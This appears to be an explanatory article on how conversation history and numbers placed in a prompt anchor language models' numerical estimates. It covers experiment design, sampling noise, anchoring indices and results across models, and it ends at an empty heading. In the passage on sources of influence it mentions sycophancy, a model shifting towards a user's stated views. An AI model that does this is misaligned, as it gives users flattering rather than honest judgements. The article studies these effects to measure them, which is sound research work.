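# How Conversation History Anchors the Numerical Judgements of Language Models

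## What does it mean for a model's answer to depend on the conversation?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People often ask one for a number, such as the probability that a bill will pass, a fair price for a used car, or a mark out of five for an essay. The model may give a different number when the question follows several earlier exchanges than when it starts a conversation, even if those exchanges are irrelevant to the question. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar effect in people called anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have just seen. In language models, the effect matters most when users treat a series of answers as separate measurements. For example, a company that uses a model judge, which is a language model that scores or classifies texts, usually assumes that earlier scores don't affect later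 ones.

### How the conversation reaches the model

A chat model keeps no memory between one reply and the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service for its Claude models is stateless, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models, with programmers appending each reply to the input of the next request.

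Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so the programmer does not have to resend it. The model still works from the same text. OpenAI bills all the earlier text in a stored chain as input, measured in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

A single-turn query is a question asked in a new conversation. In a multi-turn conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages, both the user's and its own, as input for each new reply. These messages are the conversation history. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes such a conversation as (U₁, A₁, …, U_T, A_T), where U is a user message and A is the model's reply. When the model writes A₃, its input is U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, U₃. Two of those five items are its own earlier replies, and it receives them in the same way as the user's messages.

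Researchers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. Anthropic lets programmers submit these "synthetic" replies as the model's own, so researchers can give the model two conversations that are identical except that it has apparently answered 20% in one and 70% in the other. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport, and checked that each pair of conversations differed in exactly one token. Any difference in the model's next answer then had to come from that token.

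### An answer is a draw from a distribution

Identical input can still produce different numbers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as a University of New Mexico guide explains. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, according to Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, a reference entry on the programming site Real Python:

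p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model would answer 20 with probability 0.6, 30 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.1, and that each number is a single token. These probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. The order of the candidates stays the same, but the spread changes. The average answer also changes, from 26 at T = 1 to about 23 at T = 0.5 and 29 at T = 2, so two histories can only be compared fairly at the same temperature.

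At a temperature of zero, the model should in principle pick the most likely token every time, but Anthropic warns that results are not fully deterministic even then. Users of recent models often cannot choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. Some sampling noise, the variation between answers to an identical input, is therefore always present. One answer of 20% in a fresh conversation and one of 35% after a long exchange are not enough to show that history had an effect. Showing that requires repeated answers to both inputs and a statistical comparison of the two sets.

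Researchers can read an open model's internal probabilities directly instead of sampling its replies. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) took six small open models and computed the probability of each of the 101 strings from "0%" to "100%" as a reply, rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the average answer as Σ i·p(i). This gives the whole distribution at once, but only over replies in that exact form. A model might also write "0.3" or "three in ten". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) handles this by defining the probability of an answer over a set of phrases A, written Q(A | c), where c is all the input the model has received.

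### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first had to judge whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then move up or down from it to reach their own estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel had shown 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel had shown 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

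Tversky and Kahneman explained the result as insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from an initial value and don't move far enough from it. On this account, people can also supply the starting value, or anchor, themselves. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The anchor was the student's own partial calculation, so this is the closest human parallel to self-anchoring, in which a model's later judgement moves towards a number or verdict it gave earlier.

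Valencia-Clavijo also asked the six small models the wheel question, with the same anchors of 10 and 65, but left it out of the overall rankings because the experiment is so famous that their training text may have included it. On the other questions, most shifts were towards the anchor, and their size varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo does not infer that the models adjust insufficiently in the way people do. For a language model, "anchoring" describes a relation between input and output that several different internal processes could produce.

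### Path dependence in symbols

Let q be a question, h a conversation history and Y the number the model gives. The answer is path-dependent if

P(Y | h, q) ≠ P(Y | q), although h contains nothing relevant to q.

A more general version compares two conversation histories, h₁ and h₂, that lead to the same question q. If both contain the same relevant information but P(Y | h₁, q) differs from P(Y | h₂, q), the difference comes from how the conversation reached the question. When h₂ is just h₁ rearranged, the difference is an order effect.

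For numerical answers, the simplest measure is the average answer with the conversation history minus the average without it, E[Y | h, q] − E[Y | q]. For yes/no answers, researchers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A rise from 50% to 80% increases the log-odds by about 1.39. Armstrong defines the influence of one answer on the next as the log-odds of "yes" to the second question after a first answer of "yes", minus the log-odds after a first answer of "no". A positive value means that the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the second question after a first "yes" than after a first "no".

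Most of the difficulty lies in ensuring that h contains nothing relevant. The experimenter has to guarantee this through the design, because no statistic computed from the model's answers can establish it. One way is to take the number from a wheel of fortune, so that it visibly has nothing to do with the question. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked model judges to score fixed texts from 0 to 5 and, in one condition, added a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99, regardless of the text's quality. If the judge's scores were independent of the prior score, their average would be the same with and without it.

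Suppose we ask a model in a hundred fresh conversations for the probability that the central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and its answers scatter around 30%. The distribution of those answers is the baseline, P(Y | q).

Now suppose the user mentioned one turn earlier that they live at number 85. House numbers have no bearing on interest rates, so a hundred answers given after this remark should be distributed as before. If they now centre on 38%, the model has anchored on the 85.

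The model's own first estimate is a harder case. Suppose the model answers 20% in one conversation and 45% in another, purely through sampling noise, and the user asks again in both. Without self-anchoring, the second answers would have the same distribution in both conversations. With it, they would be lower after 20% than after 45%. The average over many conversations can hide this effect completely. If a model always repeated its first number, its second answers would have the same average and spread as answers given without any history, even though each one depended entirely on the history. To detect self-anchoring, a researcher has to compare conversations with different first answers, or write the first answers into the conversation.

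### Four sources of influence

The house number is an anchor that someone else supplies. Such an anchor may be arbitrary, like a number on the wheel, or look official, like the prior scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues inserted.

A model's earlier answer can influence its later ones even when no one asks it to be consistent. Researchers isolate this influence by changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages fixed. Li and colleagues took completed conversations, replaced the earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final reply to the same user messages. They measured success at tasks such as coding and arithmetic, so their results do not directly show how earlier answers affect estimates.

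Order and framing can change an answer without adding any number to the conversation. In one condition, Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge only that a text was a revision, without giving an earlier score. Comparing this condition with the prior-score condition only partly separates framing from anchoring, because the prior-score prompt also stated how many attempts there had been.

The remaining source is pressure from the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to move towards the views a user expresses. Armstrong distinguishes this from the pull of an earlier answer by the source of the pressure. In sycophancy the view belongs to the user, whereas in Armstrong's experiments the only earlier opinion in the conversation is attributed to the model.

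In ordinary conversation these influences arrive mixed. A user who objects "surely it's more like 70%" supplies a number and applies pressure in one sentence. Even a neutral repetition of the question may work as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Experiments therefore need several comparison conditions, and *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) shows what they can reveal. The study concerns factual questions, not estimates, and cases in which a model had at first answered correctly. The researchers put the same final question to the model after four different histories, each time with an instruction to disregard any earlier claims. One of the three models, labelled L3b, gave this many correct answers out of 46:

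| History before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (fresh start) | 41 |
| A neutral exchange | 42 |
| The original question and the model's own correct answer | 32 |
| The full conversation | 16 |

Having its own correct answer in the conversation somehow made this model do worse. An unrelated exchange made no real difference, so the mere presence of earlier turns was not the cause. The other two models did slightly better after their own correct answer than after a fresh start (34 against 32 out of 34, and 31 against 29 out of 31), but these differences are small enough to be chance. The same history can evidently affect one model and barely affect another.

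### When an answer should depend on the history

People have multi-turn conversations because they want later answers to take earlier messages into account. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) prompts models with a question about a future event and a recent news item to get a new estimate of the event's likelihood. If a model has put the chance of an interest rate cut at 30% and then reads that the central bank's governor has announced that a cut is coming, it has made a mistake if it stays at 30%.

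Corrections are another case. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a memo polished for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user then explains that the review is an engineering post-mortem. They say the assistant should treat its readings of the request as hypotheses and revise them by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, so that the probability of the board-meeting reading drops to almost zero. The typical failure is a draft that still sounds like a board paper because the assistant gave its early guess too much weight relative to the later message.

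The model's own earlier reply is harder to classify. A bare "30%" contains no new information about interest rates, so a second estimate that relies on it gains only consistency. But if the reply worked through past rate decisions before arriving at 30%, the model can reuse that reasoning, and starting from scratch might give a worse answer. Answers to related questions also constrain one another. Someone who has called chess a sport has some reason to answer the next question about chess consistently with that, and Armstrong compares the earlier answer to evidence supplied in the prompt.

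Earlier scores can also be useful. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing a previous score sometimes improves calibration among human raters whose individual judgements are noisy. In their own experiment the prior scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A judge that lowers its score after seeing a poor earlier one may therefore be responding sensibly to what looks like another rater's opinion. Even so, its scores are useless as independent measurements.

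## How can an effect of history be told apart from sampling noise?

Suppose a model's answers to one question follow a bell curve centred on 31%, with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 6 points. Two answers from separate fresh conversations will then differ by 6 points or more nearly half the time. A single answer of 31% in a fresh conversation and a single answer of 37% after a long exchange are therefore no evidence that the history had an effect. Two answers of 31% don't show that it had no effect either, because chance may have cancelled a real shift.

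A single answer is more misleading for some tasks and models than for others. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times on each model. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up about 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but 34% in how many ideas the model listed.

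Multiple-choice answers also vary between repetitions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question ten times and counted the questions on which at least nine answers agreed. For the small model Llama-3-8B, this was 53% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and only 11% at 1.0. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 98% and 94% at the same temperatures. The small model's overall accuracy hardly changed between repetitions, so a stable average does not show that individual answers are stable.

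### Why identical calls give different answers

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the obvious cause of variation, the random choice of tokens. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

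The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 twice still gives 1230, but adding the two 4s first and then 1230 gives 1240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. After Thinking Machines made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

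Batching rarely changes the top-scoring token at any single step. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top-scoring token at 32,640 steps when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and every change occurred where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the same texts alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the difference. In a separate comparison of number formats, 320 tokens changed in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit format), 45 in float16 (a finer 16-bit format), and none in a 32-bit format.

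The longer a reply is, the more likely it is to contain a rare change. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model solve school maths problems, 53.8% of its solutions differed somewhere depending on whether the problem was run alone or in a batch. A model that writes a page of reasoning before its estimate is therefore more exposed to these changes than one that replies with only a number.

Numerical estimates may be more sensitive to rounding than most text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Rounding changed the raw scores by similar amounts everywhere, but it changed the probabilities appreciably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because widening the gap between two competing tokens' scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525,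 but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991. When a model answers "30", the answers "25" and "35" often had substantial probabilities too, which puts all three in the sensitive range.

Rounding noise also depends on the length of the input. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model when the input was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens and a batch of eight, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half the steps. Adding a history lengthens the input, so the same query may carry different amounts of rounding noise with and without a history. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise in both cases.

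Some variation comes from outside the model. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list retrieved documents, stored memories, live web pages and model version changes among the sources. A product that inserts a saved note about the user sends the model a different input even if the user types the same words. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) warn that providers can update a hosted model without announcing it. If a researcher collects all the answers without history on Monday and all the answers with history on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of history. Alternating between the two kinds of call prevents this.

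Temperature zero would be a poor substitute for repeated sampling even if its output were perfectly repeatable. At temperature zero, a history that raises the probability of "yes" from 20% to 45% leaves the answer at "no", so the shift goes undetected, while a history that raises it from 49% to 51% changes the answer to "yes". In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, the probability of a "true" answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to zero turns each probability into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

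### What to compare the history with

By repeating each condition enough times, researchers can establish that answers with a history differ from answers without one. To find out which feature of the history causes the difference, they need comparison conditions that share some of its features and lack others.

The simplest baseline is a set of repeated fresh queries, which shows how much the answers vary with no history. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compared model judges' yes/no verdicts in fresh conversations with their verdicts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers, and found that the history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. Fresh queries rule out sampling noise, but they don't show whether the model responded to the earlier verdicts, to the extra length or to being in the middle of a conversation. Comparing the "yes" history directly with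 the "no" history helps separate these explanations, since both contain the same number of turns.

Hiding the earlier answer tests whether the hint in a repeated question is enough to explain a change in the model's answer. The researcher lets the model answer, deletes that answer or replaces it with a placeholder, and asks again. If second answers follow the first ones only when the model can see them, repetition alone cannot be the cause. The placeholder is a possible flaw, because a model may react to an obvious gap in the text.

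A neutral history of equal length keeps the turns and the amount of text but removes the relevant content. Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", which also made the conversation much shorter. To check whether the length mattered, they tested a second version on 264 conversations, repeating the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, task scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter text does not seem to explain the gain. However, the replacements matched the originals in words, not tokens, and a page of "Acknowledged" is itself unusual text.

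Replaying conversations without edits also helps researchers avoid crediting an edit with an improvement that came from chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time, and a researcher collects only the failed conversations, edits an earlier reply in each and has the model continue. About half will now succeed even if the edit does nothing, because the original failures were due to chance and the model's responses are sampled again. Rerunning the same conversations without the edit shows how much of the improvement comes from resampling. Li and colleagues added such replays for some of their conversations.

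To check how well their results repeated, they took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs. Effects chosen for their size often shrink when repeated, so this figure probably understates how repeatable a typical edit is.

Changing one word of history and reading the log-odds is the tightest of these controls, because the length, the number of turns and the rest of the wording stay the same. Armstrong did this with yes/no answers and read the probabilities directly, so the measurement had no sampling noise. Armstrong also averaged over two versions of the instructions that listed the answer words in opposite orders, in case the model favoured whichever came first. For estimates, a researcher could change an earlier number and compare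 the probabilities of all possible replies. One limit of the method is that it compares two histories with each other, so it cannot show which of them moved the answer away from the fresh baseline. Another is that the planted answer may be one the model would never have given.

Researchers can attribute the earlier answer to someone else to test whether the model is influenced by the number itself or by having given it. They present the same 70% once as the model's own reply and once as, for example, a colleague's estimate that the user reports. An equal shift in both conditions suggests that the model responds to the number regardless of its source, while a larger shift towards its own reply suggests something closer to commitment. The comparison needs careful interpretation because a knowledgeable colleague's estimate is real evidence, and sycophancy may affect the model's response when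 the number appears in the user's message.

### Splitting up the variance

A larger experiment can vary several things at once and measure how much each contributes. Let Y be the number the model gives to question i, in wording v, after history h, on repetition r. A standard model for such data is

Y = μ + Q_i + W_v + H_h + (QW)_iv + (QH)_ih + (WH)_vh + ε_ivhr

Here μ is the overall average. Q_i, W_v and H_h are the amounts by which a particular question, wording or history raises or lowers the answer. The terms in brackets are interactions: (QH)_ih, for instance, is large when the same history moves some questions more than others. The last term, ε, is whatever changes when the researcher repeats an identical call. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

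Var(Y) = σ²_Q + σ²_W + σ²_H + σ²_QW + σ²_QH + σ²_WH + σ²_ε

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a model of this form for questions, wordings, temperatures and models. It has no term for conversation history, but one fits in naturally. When the researcher compares one chosen history with none, the history term becomes a fixed difference to estimate, and the uncertainty of that estimate is what matters. With N questions, V wordings and R repetitions of every combination, and every question asked both with and without the history, the variance of the estimated average shift is roughly

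τ²_Q / N + τ²_W / V + 2σ²_ε / (N × V × R)

where τ²_Q and τ²_W are the variances of the shift itself between questions and between wordings. Differences in the general level of the answers cancel, because each question serves as its own baseline. Extra repetitions reduce only the last term. A researcher who tests one wording a thousand times still knows nothing about how the shift varies with wording.

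The measured share of variance due to the prompt differs widely between tasks. In Messing's study of safety ratings by a panel of three model judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the questions themselves accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the wording terms together for 2.7%. By contrast, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers to changes in the prompt.

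These results conflict less than they seem to. Messing tested careful rewordings and calculated shares for an average over many items. Romanou and colleagues also added typos and stray characters, and they calculated shares for individual answers. They ran each prompt only once, so the share they attribute to the prompt includes sampling noise, and they describe that share as an upper limit.

Nguyen and Ahmad offer a rough test of whether a difference is worth interpreting. They asked 12 models survey questions about values and compared the noise from repetition and wording with the differences between models. The noise was larger than the difference in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. A study of history could apply the same test by comparing the noise with the shift from history. None of these studies varied the conversation history, so they don't show how large its share would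 be.

### Why questions count and repeated calls do not

Twenty answers to one question are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about how models behave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that all replies to a prompt share its topic, its difficulty and any influence it has on the model. An anchor may strongly shift answers about an obscure statistic and hardly affect answers about a familiar one. Asking about the obscure statistic a hundred times would measure that shift very precisely, but it wouldn't show how much the anchor affects answers about the familiar one.

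Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. *GYROval* (2026) credits the statistician Leslie Kish with the usual correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The symbol m stands for the number of measurements per question. ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between questions:

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)

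The effective sample size is the total number of measurements divided by the design effect. If the ICC is 0, measurements on the same question are no more alike than measurements on different questions, so the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is the total number of measurements. If the ICC is 1, all measurements on a question are identical, so the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of questions. The standard error, the typical error of an average, is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

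The correction for clustering can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for the DROP reading test, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating all the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and grouping them by passage gave 1.34. That is a design effect of about 9, which corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.54 if every passage has the same number of questions. In an experiment with repeated calls, each question is a cluster. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. To measure shifts, a researcher can subtract each question's average without history from its average with history and calculate the standard error from those differences.

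Sometimes even the question is too small a unit to resample when calculating uncertainty. Armstrong asked several questions about each of 120 topics, such as chess, and resampled whole topics because questions about the same topic are related. Successive answers within one conversation should also be resampled together, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

### An invented example

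Suppose a researcher collects twenty answers in fresh conversations, with an average of 31 and an SD of 6, and twenty answers after a conversation history, with an average of 37 and an SD of 7. The difference is 6 points. Its standard error is

√(6²/20 + 7²/20) = √(1.80 + 2.45) ≈ 2.06

and the usual 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.06, or about 2.0 to 10.0. (A more exact method for small samples gives 1.8 to 10.2.) The interval excludes zero. If all forty answers concern the same question in the same wording, the researcher has good evidence that this history raises the answer to this question.

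A claim about questions in general needs evidence from more than one question. Suppose the twenty answers in each condition were instead spread over several questions, the same ones in both conditions. Assume the questions have similar fresh averages and the ICC of the shifts is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of their variance lies between questions. The table shows how uncertainty grows as the same total number of calls is spread over fewer questions. The intervals use the t distribution, which widens them when there are few questions.

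| Questions | Answers per question in each condition | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval for the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.7 to 10.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.26 | 0.9 to 11.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.77 | −2.8 to 14.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.45 | −38 to 50 |

With four questions, the data no longer exclude an average shift of zero. More calls on the same questions would not change this, because an ICC of 0.2 here means that the true shifts vary between questions with an SD of about 4 points. Even with unlimited repetitions, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 12.6. Only adding new questions would narrow it much further.

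The table assumes that the ICC is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate it, and a handful of questions gives a poor estimate. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard clustered methods need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

### The slope of the second answer on the first

Self-anchoring can leave the average unchanged, so detecting it requires a measure that compares each second answer with the first answer in the same conversation. Suppose a model's first answers in four conversations are 25, 29, 33 and 37, and its second answers to the same question are 28, 30, 32 and 34. Both sets average 31, but each second answer is halfway between that conversation's first answer and 31.

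A regression slope picks this up. The researcher runs many conversations with identical prompts, asks for the estimate twice in each, and calculates

b = Σ(x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / Σ(x_k − x̄)²

where x_k and y_k are the first and second answers in conversation k, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. In the example b is 0.5: a first answer 10 points higher goes with a second answer 5 points higher. If the second answers are independent of the first, the slope is zero apart from chance. If the model copies its first answer, the slope is one. A negative slope means contrast, with second answers moving away from the first.

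A model that always added 5 to its first answer would also have a slope of one, so the researcher should check the averages too. A slope of zero rules out only a straight-line relation. A model that moved upwards after both unusually low and unusually high first answers could have a slope of zero while still depending heavily on its first answer. Plotting the pairs of answers would reveal this pattern.

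The slope has a causal interpretation because the first answers differ by chance. In ordinary use, a model that gives a high estimate may have received a more optimistic question, and the same optimism could raise its next estimate. Identical prompts rule out that explanation. Hydari and Iqbal describe a reply as a fixed function of the model, its input and the state of the random-number generator. If the model and the input are the same in every conversation, only the random numbers (and perhaps some rounding) determine whether the first answer is 25 or 37. The sampler has in effect assigned the first answers at random, as an experimenter would, and the model then produces its second answer with new random numbers. Any systematic relation between the two answers must come from the text of the first reply.

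This natural experiment works only if first answers vary, so it can fail at temperatures near zero. An unannounced model update can also create a slope without self-anchoring, by raising both answers in all later conversations. Hiding the first answer checks for this, because the slope should then fall to zero if self-anchoring caused it.

Pooling different questions is a more common mistake. Suppose two questions have average answers of 20 and 80, each with an SD of 6, and the model's second answer to a question doesn't depend on its first. The slope across all conversations is still about 0.96, because one question gets high answers both times and the other gets low ones. The researcher has to calculate the slope within each question and then average over questions, treating the questions as the independent units.

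Estimating a slope also takes many conversations. If first answers vary about as much as second answers do around the fitted line, the standard error of the slope is about 0.23 with 20 conversations and 0.10 with 100. Twenty conversations are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a slope of 0.4 from zero.

The slope measures the effect of the whole first reply. A reply that ends in 37% may have emphasized a recent run of interest rate cuts, while one that ends in 25% emphasized persistent inflation. The model receives those arguments again along with the number, and either could move the second answer. If the first reply contains only the number, the slope reflects the number alone. Otherwise, the researcher can keep the reasoning, change only the figure at its end, and measure how much the second answer changes. Suppose the natural slope is 0.6 and the second answer moves by only 0.2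 points for each point of change in the figure. Most of the dependence would then seem to come from the reasoning, although the model may respond differently to a reply whose figure contradicts its own argument because such a reply is unusual.

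## How far does a number supplied in the prompt move a model's estimate?

Psychologists usually give people an anchor in one of two ways. They ask whether a quantity is above or below a certain number before asking for an estimate, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel of fortune, or they mention an unrelated number before the question. Researchers have adapted both methods for language models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tried both on 11 models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*.

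Their comparison test is a short multi-turn conversation. The user asks how many fjords there are in Norway, adds "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" and asks for a one-word reply. After the model replies, the user asks for the number of fjords. By then the conversation history contains both the 2,500 and the model's answer to the comparison. A model that has just said "Lower" can't consistently give an estimate above 2,500, so this test mixes the effect of the supplied number with the effect of the model's earlier answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) put the comparison and the estimate into a single request, so the history contains no earlier reply, though a model may still write out its comparison before it gives the number.

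In the mention test, which takes one turn, Huang and colleagues write "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then ask for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. They compare the answers with those to the same question without the slot machine sentence.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the usual measure of an anchor's pull in 1995:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

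For the question about African countries in the United Nations, where the wheel showed 10 or 65, this gives

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The median estimate was about a third of a point higher for each extra point on the wheel. An index of 0 means the two groups gave the same median, and 1 means their medians were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index indicates contrast, meaning the group with the higher anchor gave the lower median. According to Huang and colleagues, people typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

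Jhang uses a logarithmic version of the index, which depends on ratios and so gives less weight to the occasional enormous estimate. The anchors in that experiment were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 300 would give anchors of 450 and 200. A model that answered 330 after the high anchor and 280 after the low one would have an index of ln(330/280) / ln(450/200), or about 0.20.

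A model has no single anchoring index, because the result depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crosses nine models with three kinds of system prompt, three distances between anchor and truth, three ways of delivering the anchor (in a comparison, embedded or incidental), five questions and two rules for extreme answers. That makes 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment, each with its own index.

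### How many questions does an anchor affect?

Huang and colleagues built the SynAnchors dataset, with 60 questions for the comparison test and 40 for the mention test. DeepSeek-R1 drafted questions from human examples. Annotators then filtered them, looked up the true values and tried to keep only questions that models could not already answer correctly.

The researchers asked each comparison question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05) and the index was above 0.4. For the mention test, they paired 100 answers from prompts containing the unrelated number with 100 from prompts without it. A question counted if the difference was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

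In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last two rows are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Average anchoring index | Anchored in comparison test | Anchored in mention test | Anchored overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
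| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |

Larger models were generally less affected, especially by unrelated numbers. It is less certain that reasoning reduces anchoring. In the comparison test, GPT-4o was anchored on 22 of the 60 questions, Qwen3 on 20 and DeepSeek-R1 on 19, and chance could easily produce these gaps. Huang and colleagues also asked Qwen3 each question only 30 times, so a real shift was harder to detect. They did not run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, so differences in size and training could explain any remaining gap. *How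 Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for a benefit from reasoning. It had models negotiate prices with each other, and Jhang reports that the reasoning models were less anchored there too.

These percentages depend on the thresholds. Tversky and Kahneman's own result, an index of 0.36, would not count as anchoring under a cut-off of 0.4. But Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index, so a strong shift away from the anchor counts as anchoring.

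A bigger problem with the mention test is that sampling noise counts towards its 20% threshold. Even with no anchor, two independent answers from a bell curve centred on 31 with an SD of 6 differ by about 6.8 on average, or 22% of 31. Discarding extreme answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The significance test protects against counting pure noise, but a model whose answers vary widely needs only a small average shift, in either direction, to pass both criteria. The high figures for the two smallest models may therefore partly reflect this variation. A control sentence that mentioned a slot machine but gave no number would also have helped, since any odd opening sentence might change an answer.

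The opposite risk is missing a shift that did occur. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports that, in a pricing task, GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13.12% and GPT-4.5 one of 5.67%. The other models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor. Those models may be immune to anchoring, or the anchor may have shifted their underlying probabilities without changing the price they gave, as can happen at temperature zero.

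### Why confident models resist anchors even when they are wrong

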